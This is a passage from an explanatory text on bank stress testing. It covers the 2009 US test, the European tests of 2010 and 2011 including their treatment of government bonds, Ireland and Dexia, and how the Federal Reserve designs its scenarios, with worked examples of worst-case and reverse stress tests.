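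Share prices in general were also recovering. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by about 25% in the same two months before publication. An economic recovery, or investors' expectation of one, would have helped banks even without a test. But it does not explain well the difference between weak and strong banks around particular announcements, because the event study subtracts the returns its model predicted.

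Before the test, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had also guaranteed banks' short-term debt and some of their deposits, the Federal Reserve had lent to them, and the Treasury had bought preferred shares in them. These measures probably helped prevent runs during the three months when investors knew that a test was under way but not which firms had failed. They had not restored confidence by themselves, since the cost of insuring the tested firms' debt more than doubled between the start of January and the start of March. Some officials told GAO that announcing the test so far ahead of its results may have made the uncertainty worse.

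The best evidence that disclosure helped is that banks could sell shares again. American banks issued $0.2bn of common equity in the first quarter of 2009 and $63bn in the second, mostly after 7 May and mainly by several of the tested firms. Investors could see from a published target how much a bank would raise and that it would probably not return for more a few months later. But they also knew from the Treasury's offer what would happen if too few investors came forward, so the effect of disclosure is hard to separate from the effect of the offer.

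The offer, called the Capital Assistance Program, was a backstop on fairly expensive terms. A bank would sell the Treasury preferred shares paying 9% a year and accept limits on pay and dividends. If conditions worsened, the bank could, with its supervisor's approval, convert the preferred shares into common shares at 10% below its share price on 9 February. This fixed price gave shareholders some protection if the market fell further, as it did in early March. No bank applied, and the Treasury closed the programme in November.

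The backstop could have had an effect even though nobody used the money. An investor who buys new shares in a weak bank risks losing everything if the bank cannot find enough other buyers, and a guaranteed last buyer removes much of that risk. The backstop also made it safer to publish bad results. Some observers told GAO that naming weak banks without public capital behind them could start runs on those banks.

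The February reaction supports this explanation, since investors had by then learned about the government's intentions but nothing new about any bank's loans. Peristiani and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the promise not to nationalise from that of the terms of the capital offer. They found that the cost of insuring the weak banks' debt also fell sharply, and attributed this to the promise because, they argued, the terms affected only shareholders, whose stakes the new capital might dilute. But lenders also gain when the Treasury commits capital that absorbs losses before they do, so either the promise or the capital offer could explain the fall in insurance costs.

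Ross and colleagues report that Moody's raised ratings on deposits and senior debt at the six largest banks in 2009 because it expected the government to support them. Standard & Poor's stated that it would have rated Citigroup four notches lower without government help. Critics saw a drawback in this support, because by testing the 19 largest firms and offering them capital, the government seemed to be listing the banks it would not allow to fail.

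The most likely explanation is that the disclosure and the backstop worked together, in a market that had begun to recover. The results made the banks' need for capital look limited, and the Treasury's offer made it believable that every bank would meet that need. The American case therefore cannot show how well published results would work alone. European supervisors followed the American example and published detailed results in July 2010, but they had no single treasury to back the banks.

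## The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks in July 2010 and for 90 in July 2011. They found that the banks needed €3.5bn of new capital in 2010 and €2.5bn in 2011. Four months after the 2010 results, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Less than three months after the 2011 results, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia collapsed, although it had passed the test comfortably.

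### The 2010 test

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), through which national supervisors in the EU coordinated their work, ran the 2010 test with the European Central Bank (ECB). Large international banks mostly used their own models. For smaller banks, national supervisors applied default rates supplied by the ECB. According to CEBS's *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), the adverse scenario assumed that EU output would stagnate in 2010 and fall by 0.4% in 2011, about three percentage points below forecast over the two years. Financial Mirror, a Cypriot newspaper, reported that CEBS and the ECB expected such a scenario once in 20 years, and the American scenario of 2009 once in seven.

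The pass mark was a Tier 1 capital ratio of 6%, as in the American test. American supervisors had also set a mark of 4% for common equity, which exposed the shortfall at Bank of America. CEBS set no such mark because EU countries had no shared definition of the strongest kind of capital. European banks could therefore pass with the help of preferred shares and similar instruments.

In the adverse scenario the 91 banks lost €566bn over two years but earned €508bn before those losses, so their aggregate Tier 1 ratio fell only from 10.3% to 9.2%. Their earnings in 2011 were just 4.4% lower than in 2009, partly because the scenario raised interest rates and banks could pass much of the increase on to borrowers. About 1.2 percentage points of the ratio came from capital that governments had put into the banks. BIS's *EU bank stress tests* (2010) lists the seven that failed: five Spanish savings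 banks, Hypo Real Estate of Germany and the Agricultural Bank of Greece.

### Government bonds in two books

Investors were most worried about government debt, especially Greek debt. A bank divides its assets between a trading book, for positions it means to sell, and a banking book, for loans and securities it means to keep. Bonds in the trading book are valued at market price, so the bank records a loss as soon as the price falls. A fall in the price of a government bond in the banking book generally left regulatory capital unchanged unless the bank expected the government not to pay.

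In CEBS's scenario, the yield on five-year Greek bonds rose from about 5% at the end of 2009 to 13.9% at the end of 2011. A five-year bond bought at the end of 2009 and paying 5% a year would then have three years left and be worth about 79% of its face value, because new buyers would want a 13.9% yield. CEBS calculated the price cut, or haircut, for actual Greek bonds in a similar way and got 23.1%. The haircut was 14.1% for Portugal, 12.0% for Spain and 4.7% for Germany.

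Banks applied these haircuts only to bonds in the trading book. *EU banks and sovereign debt exposures* (Blundell-Wignall and Slovik, 2010) estimated that about 83% of the banks' government bonds were in the banking book. Suppose a bank has €100bn of risk-weighted assets and would end the scenario with €7.5bn of Tier 1 capital before any loss on government bonds. It holds €10bn of Greek bonds, with €8.3bn in the banking book and €1.7bn in the trading book.

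| Haircut of 23.1% applied to | Loss | Tier 1 ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading book only (€1.7bn) | €0.4bn | 7.1% | Pass |
| Both books (€10bn) | €2.3bn | 5.2% | Fail |

Blundell-Wignall and Slovik put the banks' total trading-book loss at about €26bn, and calculated that the same haircuts would have cost another €139bn in the banking book. (CEBS's detailed results give €28bn for the trading book. Its summary gives €39bn, apparently by mistake, since the detailed results use that figure for loan losses caused by higher interest rates.) The extra €139bn would have lowered the aggregate Tier 1 ratio by about 1.1 percentage points, leaving it well above 6%. But the losses would have been very uneven across banks. Greek banks held Greek government debt worth 226% of their Tier 1 capital, so a 23.1% haircut on all of it would have wiped out about half of that capital.

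The official reason for exempting the banking book is in a footnote to MFSA's *Questions & Answers 2010 EU-wide stress testing exercise* (2019), the Maltese financial supervisor's online copy of the 2010 document. European governments had just set up a rescue fund, the European Financial Stability Facility, and CEBS took this as assurance that no member state would default. As a European body, CEBS could hardly have published a scenario in which one defaulted despite the fund.

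Blundell-Wignall and Slovik accepted that a default before the end of 2011 was very unlikely, because the fund was large enough to finance the weakest countries until then. But they objected that investors also had to consider what would happen after the support ran out, when many of the bonds would still be outstanding. They also argued that if a bank failed, whoever wound it up would have to sell its bonds at market prices, whichever book they had been in.

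CEBS did publish each bank's holdings of government bonds, so investors could apply their own haircuts. BIS reported that investors welcomed these figures and that bank shares rose 2% on the first trading day after the results.

### The Irish banks

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland were the only Irish banks in the sample. Both passed, with Tier 1 ratios of about 6.5% and 7.1%. Their main problem was property lending, so a tougher treatment of government bonds would not have revealed it.

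The ECB's assumptions for Ireland were surprisingly mild. Even in the adverse scenario, Irish output fell by 2.1% in 2010 and then grew by 1.0% in 2011. The probability of default on Irish mortgages rose by only 3.6% from its level at the end of 2009, so a probability of 5% would have become 5.2%. For loans to Irish companies the increase was 22%, compared with 365% for Greek companies. These figures implied that the worst of the Irish property crash was already over. Large banks could use their own models instead, but supervisors checked them against the ECB's figures. CEBS also let banks count capital raisings that they had announced before July but not completed, and Allied Irish's supervisor had ordered it in March to raise €7.4bn.

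In the autumn of 2010, depositors and lenders withdrew money from the Irish banks, which came to depend on central bank loans. The government's borrowing costs rose as it put more and more public money into Anglo Irish Bank, a failed property lender outside the CEBS sample. In late November Ireland agreed an €85bn rescue with the EU and the International Monetary Fund, including up to €35bn for its banks.

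One condition was a new stress test. The Central Bank of Ireland published the results on 31 March 2011 in *The Financial Measures Programme Report* and told four banks to raise a total of €24bn. Allied Irish needed €13.3bn and Bank of Ireland €5.2bn, together more than five times the shortfall that CEBS had found across the EU eight months earlier.

The Irish test differed from CEBS's in several ways:

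- The central bank hired an outside firm, BlackRock Solutions, to examine the banks' loans and estimate losses over the whole life of each loan.
- The scenario ran for three years and had Irish house prices, which had already fallen steeply, fall by about another third.
- Banks needed a core Tier 1 ratio of 6% in the adverse scenario and 10.5% in the baseline. Core Tier 1 excludes most preferred shares and similar instruments.
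- The central bank added a buffer of €5.3bn for losses beyond the scenario.
- A parallel exercise set targets for reducing the banks' dependence on short-term funding. The capital requirement included the losses they would make by selling loans to meet those targets.

Part of the €24bn therefore reflects higher pass marks and a weaker economy. Even so, a method that relied less on the banks' own estimates found far larger losses. The Irish authorities could also safely publish a large figure, because the rescue programme already included the money to cover it. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011), the state provided most of the new capital. But in July private investors agreed to buy roughly a third of Bank of Ireland, which suggests they believed the figures.

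### The 2011 test

The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS at the start of 2011 and tried to correct the faults that critics had found. It required a core Tier 1 ratio of 5%, defined the same way for every bank. Its scenario put output four percentage points below forecast, and banks had to assume that their own funding would become more expensive. When some banks forecast that higher interest rates would increase their income, the EBA capped their net interest income at its 2010 level.

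The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) gives results with and without the capital that banks raised or committed to raise in the first four months of 2011.

| | Without new capital | With new capital |
|---|---|---|
| Banks below 5% | 20 | 8 |
| Shortfall | €26.8bn | €2.5bn |
| Aggregate core Tier 1 ratio, end of scenario | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| Irish banks' ratio, end of scenario | −0.1% | 9.8% |

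The small published shortfall therefore understates what the test achieved. Banks raised about €50bn in those four months, partly because they knew the test was coming, although a third of the money came from governments. The count depended heavily on this capital, as Ireland's ratio shows. Without it, the three Irish banks would have had no capital left.

The EBA had limited authority over the banks. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that a German regional bank, which would have been the ninth to fail, withdrew from the test at a late stage after the EBA refused to count some of its capital.

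The EBA still did not apply market haircuts to government bonds in the banking book. Instead, in June it told banks to make provisions for them, using the expected-loss formula. The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2011), a note of additional guidance, gives the steps. A bank took the government's credit rating, lowered it by two notches if it was between AA and A−, or by four if it was weaker, and looked up how often companies with the resulting rating had defaulted within two years. It multiplied that frequency by an assumed loss of 40%. Greece's rating fell to the bottom category, where 36.15% of companies had defaulted, so the provision was

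36.15% × 40% ≈ 14.5%

The table compares these provisions with the haircuts on five-year bonds in the trading book. The provisions are calculated here from the lowest rating each country had from any of the three main agencies.

| Government | Haircut, trading book | Provision, banking book |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 18.1% | 14.5% |
| Portugal | 21.7% | 2.3% |
| Ireland | 19.4% | 2.3% |
| Italy | 8.4% | 0.1% |
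| Spain | 9.0% | 0.1% |

On the EBA's own figures, a bank would lose 40% on its Greek bonds if Greece defaulted and nothing if it paid. The formula averaged these outcomes into a loss of 14.5%, although the test was supposed to show a bad outcome. In March 2012 Greece cut the face value of its privately held bonds by 53.5%.

Provisions and haircuts together came to €22bn, or about 1.2% of the €1.8tn of EU government debt that the banks held.

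### Dexia

Dexia lent mainly to local governments, for long periods and at low risk, and financed much of this lending with short-term borrowing. It ended the 2011 scenario with a core Tier 1 ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the pass mark. By early October it could no longer borrow enough to continue. Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank for €4bn, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90bn of borrowing by the rest of the group.

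Losses on Greek bonds alone cannot explain Dexia's collapse. The bank had about €3.5bn of Greek government debt and about €141bn of risk-weighted assets. Writing off every Greek bond would have lowered its capital ratio by 2.5 percentage points, to about 8%.

The larger problem was funding. In the middle of 2011 Dexia depended on roughly €100bn of short-term borrowing, and lenders became unwilling to renew it. Falling interest rates made this worse, because Dexia had used derivatives to protect itself against rising rates. As rates fell, it had to hand over more cash as security to the banks on the other side. This was a shortage of liquidity, which a capital test does not measure. The EBA had modelled a higher price for funding but assumed funding would be available.

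The two problems were connected, however. Lenders were more likely to leave a bank holding bonds that might default, and bonds that had lost value could secure only smaller loans. Selling assets to raise cash also turned hidden losses into actual ones. Dexia lost about €4bn in the second quarter of 2011, mostly because it marked down assets it planned to sell. Blundell-Wignall and Slovik had warned of something close to this about a year earlier.

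### Spanish and Cypriot banks that passed

Seven of the 16 banks that passed the 2011 test with a ratio below 6% were Spanish. One of them, the group of seven savings banks that became BFA-Bankia, had a ratio of about 5.4% and had also passed in 2010. The Spanish government took control of it in May 2012, and it received about €22bn of public capital in all. That summer Spain obtained a European credit line of up to €100bn for its banks and used about €41bn of it. Spain's two largest banks, Santander and BBVA, had passed both tests and needed none of this money.

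Both Cypriot participants, Marfin Popular and Bank of Cyprus, passed in 2010 and 2011, though one of them needed newly raised capital to pass the second time. Judging by figures from the European Banking Authority, they held about €5.9bn of Greek government debt. A 14.5% provision on this debt would be less than €1bn. The Greek restructuring of 2012 cut the face value of holdings that size by more than €3bn, and the new bonds investors received were worth less than their face value. The banks also lost heavily on loans in Greece. In March 2013 Cyprus closed Marfin Popular, by then renamed Cyprus Popular Bank, and Bank of Cyprus had to convert almost half of its uninsured deposits, those above €100,000, into shares.

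### The recapitalisation of late 2011

The EBA had admitted some of these limits when it published its results. It called bringing every bank above 5% "necessary but not sufficient". It acknowledged that the test did not directly capture every possible outcome of the government debt crisis, and warned that funding could become scarce if the crisis worsened further. It added that the effects on investors' confidence might be more serious than the direct losses on bonds.

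In December 2011 the EBA went further and told large banks to reach a core Tier 1 ratio of 9% by June 2012, after valuing the government bonds in both their banking and trading books at market prices. The combined shortfall was €114.7bn, compared with €2.5bn in July. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the July test required a ratio of 5% after a hypothetical recession, while the new requirement was 9% with no recession scenario. Much of the increase came from this change, but the EBA had also dropped the treatment of government bonds that it had defended in the summer.

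### Two verdicts on the loss estimates

Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, compared the official results in Europe and the United States with a measure based on share prices. They estimated from past data how far each bank's shares would fall if the whole stock market dropped by 40% in six months. They then asked how much capital the bank would lack:

shortfall = k × (debt + value of shares after the fall) − value of shares after the fall

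Here k is the share of its assets that a bank should fund with equity. Suppose a bank owes €95bn, its shares are worth €5bn, and k is 5.5%. If the shares fell by 60%, to €2bn, the bank would have €97bn of assets and should have 5.5% of that, or €5.3bn, in equity. It would be €3.3bn short. For the European banks in the 2011 test, the shortfalls added up to hundreds of billions of euros.

The total depends heavily on k, and share prices in 2011 may have reflected panic as well as information. The ranking of banks is more informative. Acharya and colleagues found that the official ranking had little in common with the market's when supervisors measured capital against risk-weighted assets, but was closer to it when they used total assets. Banks that looked strongest on the risk-weighted measure did no better than others when the crisis worsened in the second half of 2011. Dexia, for example,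 had core Tier 1 capital of about 12% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010 but only 3% of total assets, because loans to governments and local authorities had very low risk weights.

Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) reached a more favourable view in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*. Comparing a bank's projected losses with its actual losses is unfair if the scenario never happened, so they first worked out what the projections implied for the economy that did occur. Suppose a bank projected loan losses of 1% with growth of 1.5%, and losses of 2% with growth of −0.5%. Each point of lost growth then adds half a point of losses. If growth turned out to be 0.5%, actual losses should be compared with the 1.5% that the bank's projections implied. Using several economic variables, they found that the projections predicted actual losses well and were not too low on average. They also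 found some evidence, though, that banks in countries with weaker banking systems underestimated how much a bad economy would cost them.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The backtest covers loan losses under given economic conditions, which the European models seem to have estimated reasonably well across the EU as a whole. It does not cover a government default or a loss of funding, which the scenarios left out. An average across Europe can also be accurate even when the estimates are too low in the few countries where banks are about to fail.

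### Why a government might prefer a soft test

*Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) offers an explanation for why the European tests were mild. In its model, investors cannot tell sound banks from weak ones, so they charge every bank a high price for new funding, and sound banks may choose not to raise money and lend it. A frank test solves this by identifying the sound banks, but it also exposes the weak ones, whose short-term lenders may then run and force them to sell good assets at a loss.

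A government can safely publish everything if it has the money to guarantee or recapitalise the weak banks. One that lacks the money has to choose between a run if it discloses and a frozen market if it doesn't, so it may prefer a vague test. In the model, the government with money can also end up spending less, because disclosure revives private lending and fewer banks need help.

The sequence of events fits this explanation fairly well. American supervisors published large shortfalls in 2009, backed by the Treasury's offer of capital. Ireland published its €24bn shortfall after the rescue money was in place, and Spain published the results of a much tougher test in 2012 only after European governments had offered it a credit line. In 2010 and 2011, Europe had no common fund that could put capital directly into banks. But Germany had ample money and still did not press for a harsher test,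 and other explanations fit too. National supervisors checked the results of their own country's banks and had reasons to avoid embarrassing them. The refusal to model a government default also protected governments' borrowing as much as it protected banks.

### What the EBA does differently now

In its 2025 test, the EBA examined 64 banks with about 75% of EU banking assets. The scenario lasted three years and reduced EU output by a cumulative 6.3%. Under this scenario, the banks lost €547bn and their aggregate CET1 ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points to about 12%. The fall was three times as large as in the 2011 test, but the final ratio was much higher.

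The EBA has set no common pass mark since 2016. Supervisors use each bank's result to help decide how much capital to ask it to hold above the minimum. Banks still make most of the projections, but in 2025 the EBA used a central model for net interest income, which banks had tended to overstate in earlier tests. In 2014 the ECB replaced national authorities as the main supervisor of the largest euro-area banks.

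Government bonds that a bank carries at market value now lose value in the scenario, whether they are in its trading book or its banking book. For bonds carried at cost, the bank still counts only credit losses and ignores the fall in price, the kind of loss that contributed to bank runs in the United States in 2023. The EBA still tests banks' capital and does not model what would happen if a bank's lenders refused to renew their loans.

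## How a stress scenario is chosen

In 2010 and 2011, banks with large holdings of Greek bonds could pass the European stress tests because their scenarios did not include a government default. A loss model can only estimate losses that the scenario would cause, so the choice of scenario limits which risks a test can detect.

The Federal Reserve has had a published policy on choosing stress scenarios since 2013. The version in force when it set the 2026 scenario, Federal Reserve (2019), contains guides for how far two variables, unemployment and house prices, should move. Each guide is a rule or a range. In October 2025, in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), staff asked the Board to add guides for other variables. The proposal itself, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025),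 explains the reasons for the existing and proposed guides.

The Federal Reserve's severely adverse scenarios all follow what it calls a recession approach, which gives them the features of severe American recessions since the Second World War. In the current scenario, as in 2007–2009, investors suddenly avoid risk, asset prices fall, and a long recession follows.

### Unemployment

The Federal Reserve sets the unemployment rate first, because it considers unemployment the best single indicator of a bad economy, and then chooses other variables to match. The rate rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters. If that would leave it below 10%, the Federal Reserve usually raises the peak to at least 10%.

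| Unemployment at the start | Peak | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 10% | 6.5 points |
| 4.5% (the 2026 test) | 10% | 5.5 points |
| 6% | 10–11% | 4–5 points |
| 9% | 12–14% | 3–5 points |

The range of 3 to 5 points covers every severe recession of the past half-century except the pandemic recession of 2020. According to the Federal Reserve, unemployment reached 10% on average in severe recessions.

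The 10% floor deliberately makes the rise in unemployment larger when unemployment starts low. In a long boom, few borrowers default, so banks come to expect few defaults and take more risk. A test that added a standard shock to those good conditions would project small losses just when risks had built up. In a slump, many bad loans have already defaulted, and banks may be refusing credit even to sound borrowers. A harsher test then could make them cut lending further.

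If the scenario always raised unemployment to 10%, the test would be almost meaningless when unemployment already stood at 9%. If it always raised unemployment by 4 points, it would be mild in a boom and severe in a slump. The Federal Reserve considered combining the two rules, so that the peak would be 10% or 4 points above the starting rate, whichever was higher. It chose to keep a range of possible increases instead, because it wants to be able to choose a rise of only 3 points when unemployment is already high.

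The Federal Reserve says it wants the stress test to avoid adding to the swings of the business cycle, not to offset them. A scenario with a larger rise in unemployment in good times fits that aim if the larger rise only makes up for the lower starting rate.

The proposal also fixes the path to the peak, which is a curve that rises quickly and then flattens:

unemployment in quarter t = peak − (peak − start) × (1 − t/T)²

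T is the quarter in which the peak occurs, which was the seventh quarter of the 2026 scenario. Starting from 4.5%, the formula gives 6.0%, 7.2%, 8.2%, 9.0%, 9.6%, 9.9% and 10.0%. More than a quarter of the rise comes in the first three months, which leaves banks little time to adapt.

### House prices

House prices need a different kind of rule. They tend to rise over time, so a level that was alarming in 2006 may be normal twenty years later. They are also only weakly related to national unemployment, and a scenario that copied their typical path in a recession would probably be too mild.

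The guide therefore uses the ratio of house prices to disposable income per person. In most circumstances the ratio falls by 25% or to its early 2012 low, whichever is the larger fall. Suppose that low was 70. If the ratio is now 100, it falls by 30%, to 70. If it is now 80, falling to 70 would be a drop of only 12.5%, so the 25% minimum applies and the ratio ends at 60. The fall is larger after a boom, as is the rise in unemployment.

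The 25% minimum is the average fall in the ratio of house prices to income over three national housing slumps, which began in 1980, 1989 and 2006. The last was by far the worst, with the ratio falling more than 40%. The Federal Reserve also points to regional slumps in Texas in the 1980s and in New England and California in the early 1990s. House prices there fell only moderately in themselves but steeply relative to income, and each slump led to a regional banking crisis.

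The Federal Reserve multiplies the ratio by the scenario's income per person to get a house price. In the 2026 scenario, house prices fall by about 30%. The 2012 low must have determined that figure, because the 25% minimum would produce it only if income per person also fell by almost 7%. In the scenario, total real income falls by only about 1%, and consumer prices keep rising. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) confirms that the fall is somewhat smaller than in the 2025 scenario because house prices had become lower relative to income.

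OFHEO's test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a serious fault in its timing, because house prices in its scenario rose for the first ten quarters. Under the proposed guide, 20% of the fall comes in the first quarter, another 20% in the second, and the rest in equal steps until a low point between the eighth and tenth quarters. In the three national housing slumps, the ratio took much longer to reach its low, between 19 and 30 quarters, but the Federal Reserve has to compress the fall because the test counts capital over only nine quarters. The scenario runs for 13 quarters because a bank's provisions in the ninth depend on losses expected over the following year.

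### The rest of the 2026 scenario

The scenario has 28 variables, 16 of them for the United States. The table shows the main American ones, measured from the last quarter of 2025. The VIX is an index of how volatile investors expect share prices to be. A spread is the gap between a borrower's interest rate and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, and BBB is a middling credit rating.

| Variable | Start | High or low point | Quarter | Basis |
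|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.5% | 10% | 7 | Existing guide |
| House prices | | −30% | 8 | Existing guide |
| Commercial property prices | | −39% | 8 | Proposed guide |
| Share prices | | −58% | 3 | Proposed guide |
| VIX | 26 | 72 | 2 | Proposed guide |
| Spread on BBB corporate bonds | 1.0 points | 5.7 points | 3 | Proposed guide |
| Spread on mortgages | 2.1 points | 3.4 points | 3 | Proposed guide |
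| Ten-year Treasury yield | 4.1% | 2.3% | 4 | Proposed guide |
| Output (real GDP) | | −4.6% | 6 | Model |
| Inflation | 2.8% | 1.0% | 4 | Model |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2 | Model |

The guide for commercial property (such as offices, shops and warehouses) sets a price fall of between 30% and 45%. This range includes the 39% fall between 2007 and 2009. The lower end matches the typical four-year price rise between 2013 and 2024, about 30%, on the view that a rise of that size could reverse. The upper end is close to the 43% rise in the four years to 2015.

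Within such ranges, the Federal Reserve aimed in 2026 for a point about two-thirds of the way towards the severe end. The range for the mortgage spread is an increase of 0.7 to 1.6 points, which gives 0.7 + ⅔ × 0.9 = 1.3 points, the figure in the scenario. The same calculation gives a 40% fall in commercial property prices, close to the 39% it used. The Federal Reserve justified this severity by pointing out that share prices had risen by 41% in two years and house prices by 37% in five. Under the guide for share prices, the fall is also larger if they have risen more in the past year.

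The Federal Reserve could have left itself less discretion. For commercial property, it considered a formula that would reverse the previous four years of price growth, with a minimum fall of 35% and a maximum of 45%. The formula would have produced falls of 35% in the tests of 2021 to 2023, while the actual scenarios used about 40%. Few buildings were sold in those years, so recorded prices probably made the market look healthier than it was, and a formula based on them would not have accounted for this.

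A small economic model supplies the last three rows of the table. It starts from the path of unemployment and applies three standard relationships. Okun's law links higher unemployment to lower output, and the Phillips curve links it to lower inflation. The Taylor rule then gives the short-term interest rate a central bank would choose in response to weak output and low inflation. These links keep the variables consistent, but they mean the recession always comes with falling inflation and low short-term rates.

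For other countries, the scenario reproduces the shock of 2007–2009. By the end of 2026, output in the euro area, Britain and Japan is about 7.5% below the baseline. Output in early 2009 was below the April 2008 forecasts by roughly the same amount.

The Federal Reserve published a draft of the scenario in October 2025 and received five comments. According to its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026), no commenter asked for a fundamentally different type of scenario, but one called the draft overly severe and implausible in current markets. The final version kept the draft's overall severity.

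### The global market shock and the largest counterparty

A recession that develops over two years is a poor test of a trading desk, which can lose billions in a few days. Banks with large trading books therefore face a second component, the global market shock, which is a long list of sudden changes in share prices, interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and credit spreads. In 2026 it applied to eight of the 32 banks.

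The Federal Reserve applied the shock to the positions each bank held on 17 October 2025. The shock represents about one month of price movements in markets that are usually easy to trade in, such as government bonds, and three months in markets where sellers may struggle to find buyers, such as some securities backed by loans. All the losses count in the first quarter, and the Federal Reserve assumes that the bank recovers none of them later, so they reduce capital throughout the scenario.

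The 2026 shock assumed fear of persistent inflation, as in the oil crisis of the 1970s. Treasury yields and commodity prices rose while share prices fell, whereas in the 2025 shock yields and commodity prices had fallen. In 2026 the trading desk therefore faced rising interest rates while the rest of the bank faced falling ones. The test adds the losses from both together, even though the two sets of conditions do not form one coherent economy.

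A trading desk can gain or lose depending on whether interest rates rise or fall, so a bank's result may depend on which scenario the Federal Reserve chooses that year. In September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized changes meant partly to make the capital requirements based on the test less volatile.

Ten banks also each had to assume that their largest counterparty defaulted without warning. A counterparty is the other side of a contract, such as a hedge fund that has traded derivatives with the bank or borrowed securities from it. The ten were the eight banks with large trading books, plus Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, which mainly look after assets for investors.

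"Largest" refers to the loss the default would cause after the market shock. Suppose that after the shock one fund owes a bank $8bn and has posted collateral worth $7.5bn, while another owes $5bn and has posted $3.5bn. The second fund defaults in the test, because the bank's unprotected claim on it is $1.5bn, compared with $0.5bn on the first. Banks leave out the US government, other governments with high credit ratings, some international institutions and qualifying clearing houses.

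In the American scenario, the Federal Reserve chooses one set of events for all banks, except for the counterparty default. Each bank has to search its own contracts for the default that would cause its largest loss.

### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

A search of this kind could produce the whole scenario. Breuer and colleagues (2009) start from a bank's exposures and look for the combination of events that would hurt the bank most, within a limit on how unusual it can be.

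Take a bank with two assets. It has $60m of the first and $40m of the second, which can be written as exposures w = (60, 40). In a typical year the first asset's price varies with a standard deviation of 10% and the second's with one of 20%, and the correlation between them is 0.5. A covariance matrix Σ contains this information:

Σ = [0.01, 0.01; 0.01, 0.04]

The diagonal entries are the squares of the standard deviations, and the other two are each 0.5 × 10% × 20%. For simplicity, we assume that the average change in each price is zero.

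A scenario x is a pair of price changes, and its distance from normal is √(x′Σ⁻¹x), called the Mahalanobis distance. With a single asset, this is the number of standard deviations by which the price moves. With several, it also accounts for correlation. A fall in both prices counts as less unusual than a fall in one and a rise in the other, because the two prices usually move together.

Suppose the supervisor accepts every scenario up to a distance of k. Among these, the one that costs the bank most, and the loss it causes, are

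x* = −kΣw / √(w′Σw)  and  worst loss = k√(w′Σw)

For this bank Σw = (1.0, 2.2), so w′Σw = 60 × 1.0 + 40 × 2.2 = 148, and its square root is about 12.17. With k = 3, the worst loss is $36.5m. It occurs when the first price falls by 24.7% and the second by 54.3%. The second price falls further because it is more volatile.

A second bank also owns $60m of the first asset but has bet against the second, so its exposures are (60, −40) and it gains when the second asset's price falls. The table shows what each bank gains or loses in the two worst-case scenarios.

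| Scenario | Exposures (60, 40) | Exposures (60, −40) |
|---|---|---|
| First bank's worst: −24.7%, −54.3% | −$36.5m | +$6.9m |
| Second bank's worst: −8.3%, +41.6% | +$11.6m | −$21.6m |

If the supervisor designed its scenario around the first bank, the second would report a profit and seem to need no capital, even though it would lose $21.6m in an equally plausible scenario. Using the same scenario for every bank can therefore hide a bank's main risk. A more severe scenario would not necessarily reveal it, since making this one twice as harsh would only double the second bank's profit.

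The search still requires somebody to choose k, and the meaning of k changes with the number of variables. If price changes follow a normal distribution, about 99% of outcomes fall within a distance of 3 when there are two variables, but only about 47% do when there are ten.

The result also depends on estimates from past data. If the true correlation is zero instead of 0.5, the second bank's worst loss is $30m, because the two positions no longer partly offset each other. Correlations often change in a crisis, and the same weakness undermined a 2002 estimate that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were almost certain to survive.

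The Federal Reserve also considered forecasting the economy and then picking an outcome with, say, a 5% or 1% chance of happening. It rejected this method partly because the probabilities would depend on the forecasting model. It also thought that people find a recession easier to understand than a point in a probability distribution, and the recession approach guarantees that the scenario includes a recession. These objections also apply to the worst-case search, because it needs a statistical model to decide which scenarios are plausible.

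Giving every bank the same scenario lets investors compare the results. It also shows whether many banks would lose money at once, which is what supervisors worry about most. If one bank is in trouble while another is making a profit, the profitable bank may be able to take over some of the other's lending. That profit does not make the bank safe, however, and a large bank that fails alone can still do a lot of damage.

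### Reverse stress tests and multiple scenarios

A reverse stress test uses the same information to find the least unusual event that would make a bank fail. In the example, if a bank has capital of C, the distance to that event is

k = C / √(w′Σw)

With $20m of capital, the first bank fails at a distance of 1.6, when the two prices fall by 13.5% and 29.7%. The second bank, with the same capital, fails at 2.8, when the first price falls by 7.7% and the second rises by 38.5%. The second bank is safer, but its most likely cause of failure is a sharp rise in the price of the asset it has bet against, which an ordinary test built around falling prices would miss.

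Real banks have thousands of exposures, and no covariance matrix includes a loss of confidence or a fraud. Much of a reverse stress test is therefore discussion. Managers agree on what would count as failure, such as running out of capital or being unable to repay depositors. They list chains of events that could lead to it, ask how plausible each one is, and decide whether to change the business.

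The method might have helped with Dexia. If its managers or supervisors had started by assuming that the bank failed, instead of assuming a recession, they would have had to ask what might stop lenders from renewing its short-term borrowing. Doubts about Dexia's government bonds were one obvious answer.

Reverse tests are less suitable for setting capital requirements. Many events can make the same bank fail, and deciding which matter requires the same judgement about plausibility as choosing a scenario. The results are also hard to compare across banks. And a bank's managers have little reason to look hard for weaknesses if the supervisor will use them to demand more capital.

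Another remedy is to run the same several scenarios on every bank and count each bank's worst result. With both scenarios from the table, the supervisor would find a loss of $36.5m at the first bank and $21.6m at the second, and could still compare the two. The scenarios need to differ in direction, not just in severity, because a bank that profits from a severe recession will usually profit from a milder version of it.

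If each of the Federal Reserve's 28 variables can either rise or fall, there are about 268 million possible combinations of directions. Most make no economic sense, but supervisors have to decide which few to run. Each extra scenario can raise a bank's capital requirement but never lower it, so a supervisor that adds scenarios is asking for more capital overall unless it makes each one milder.

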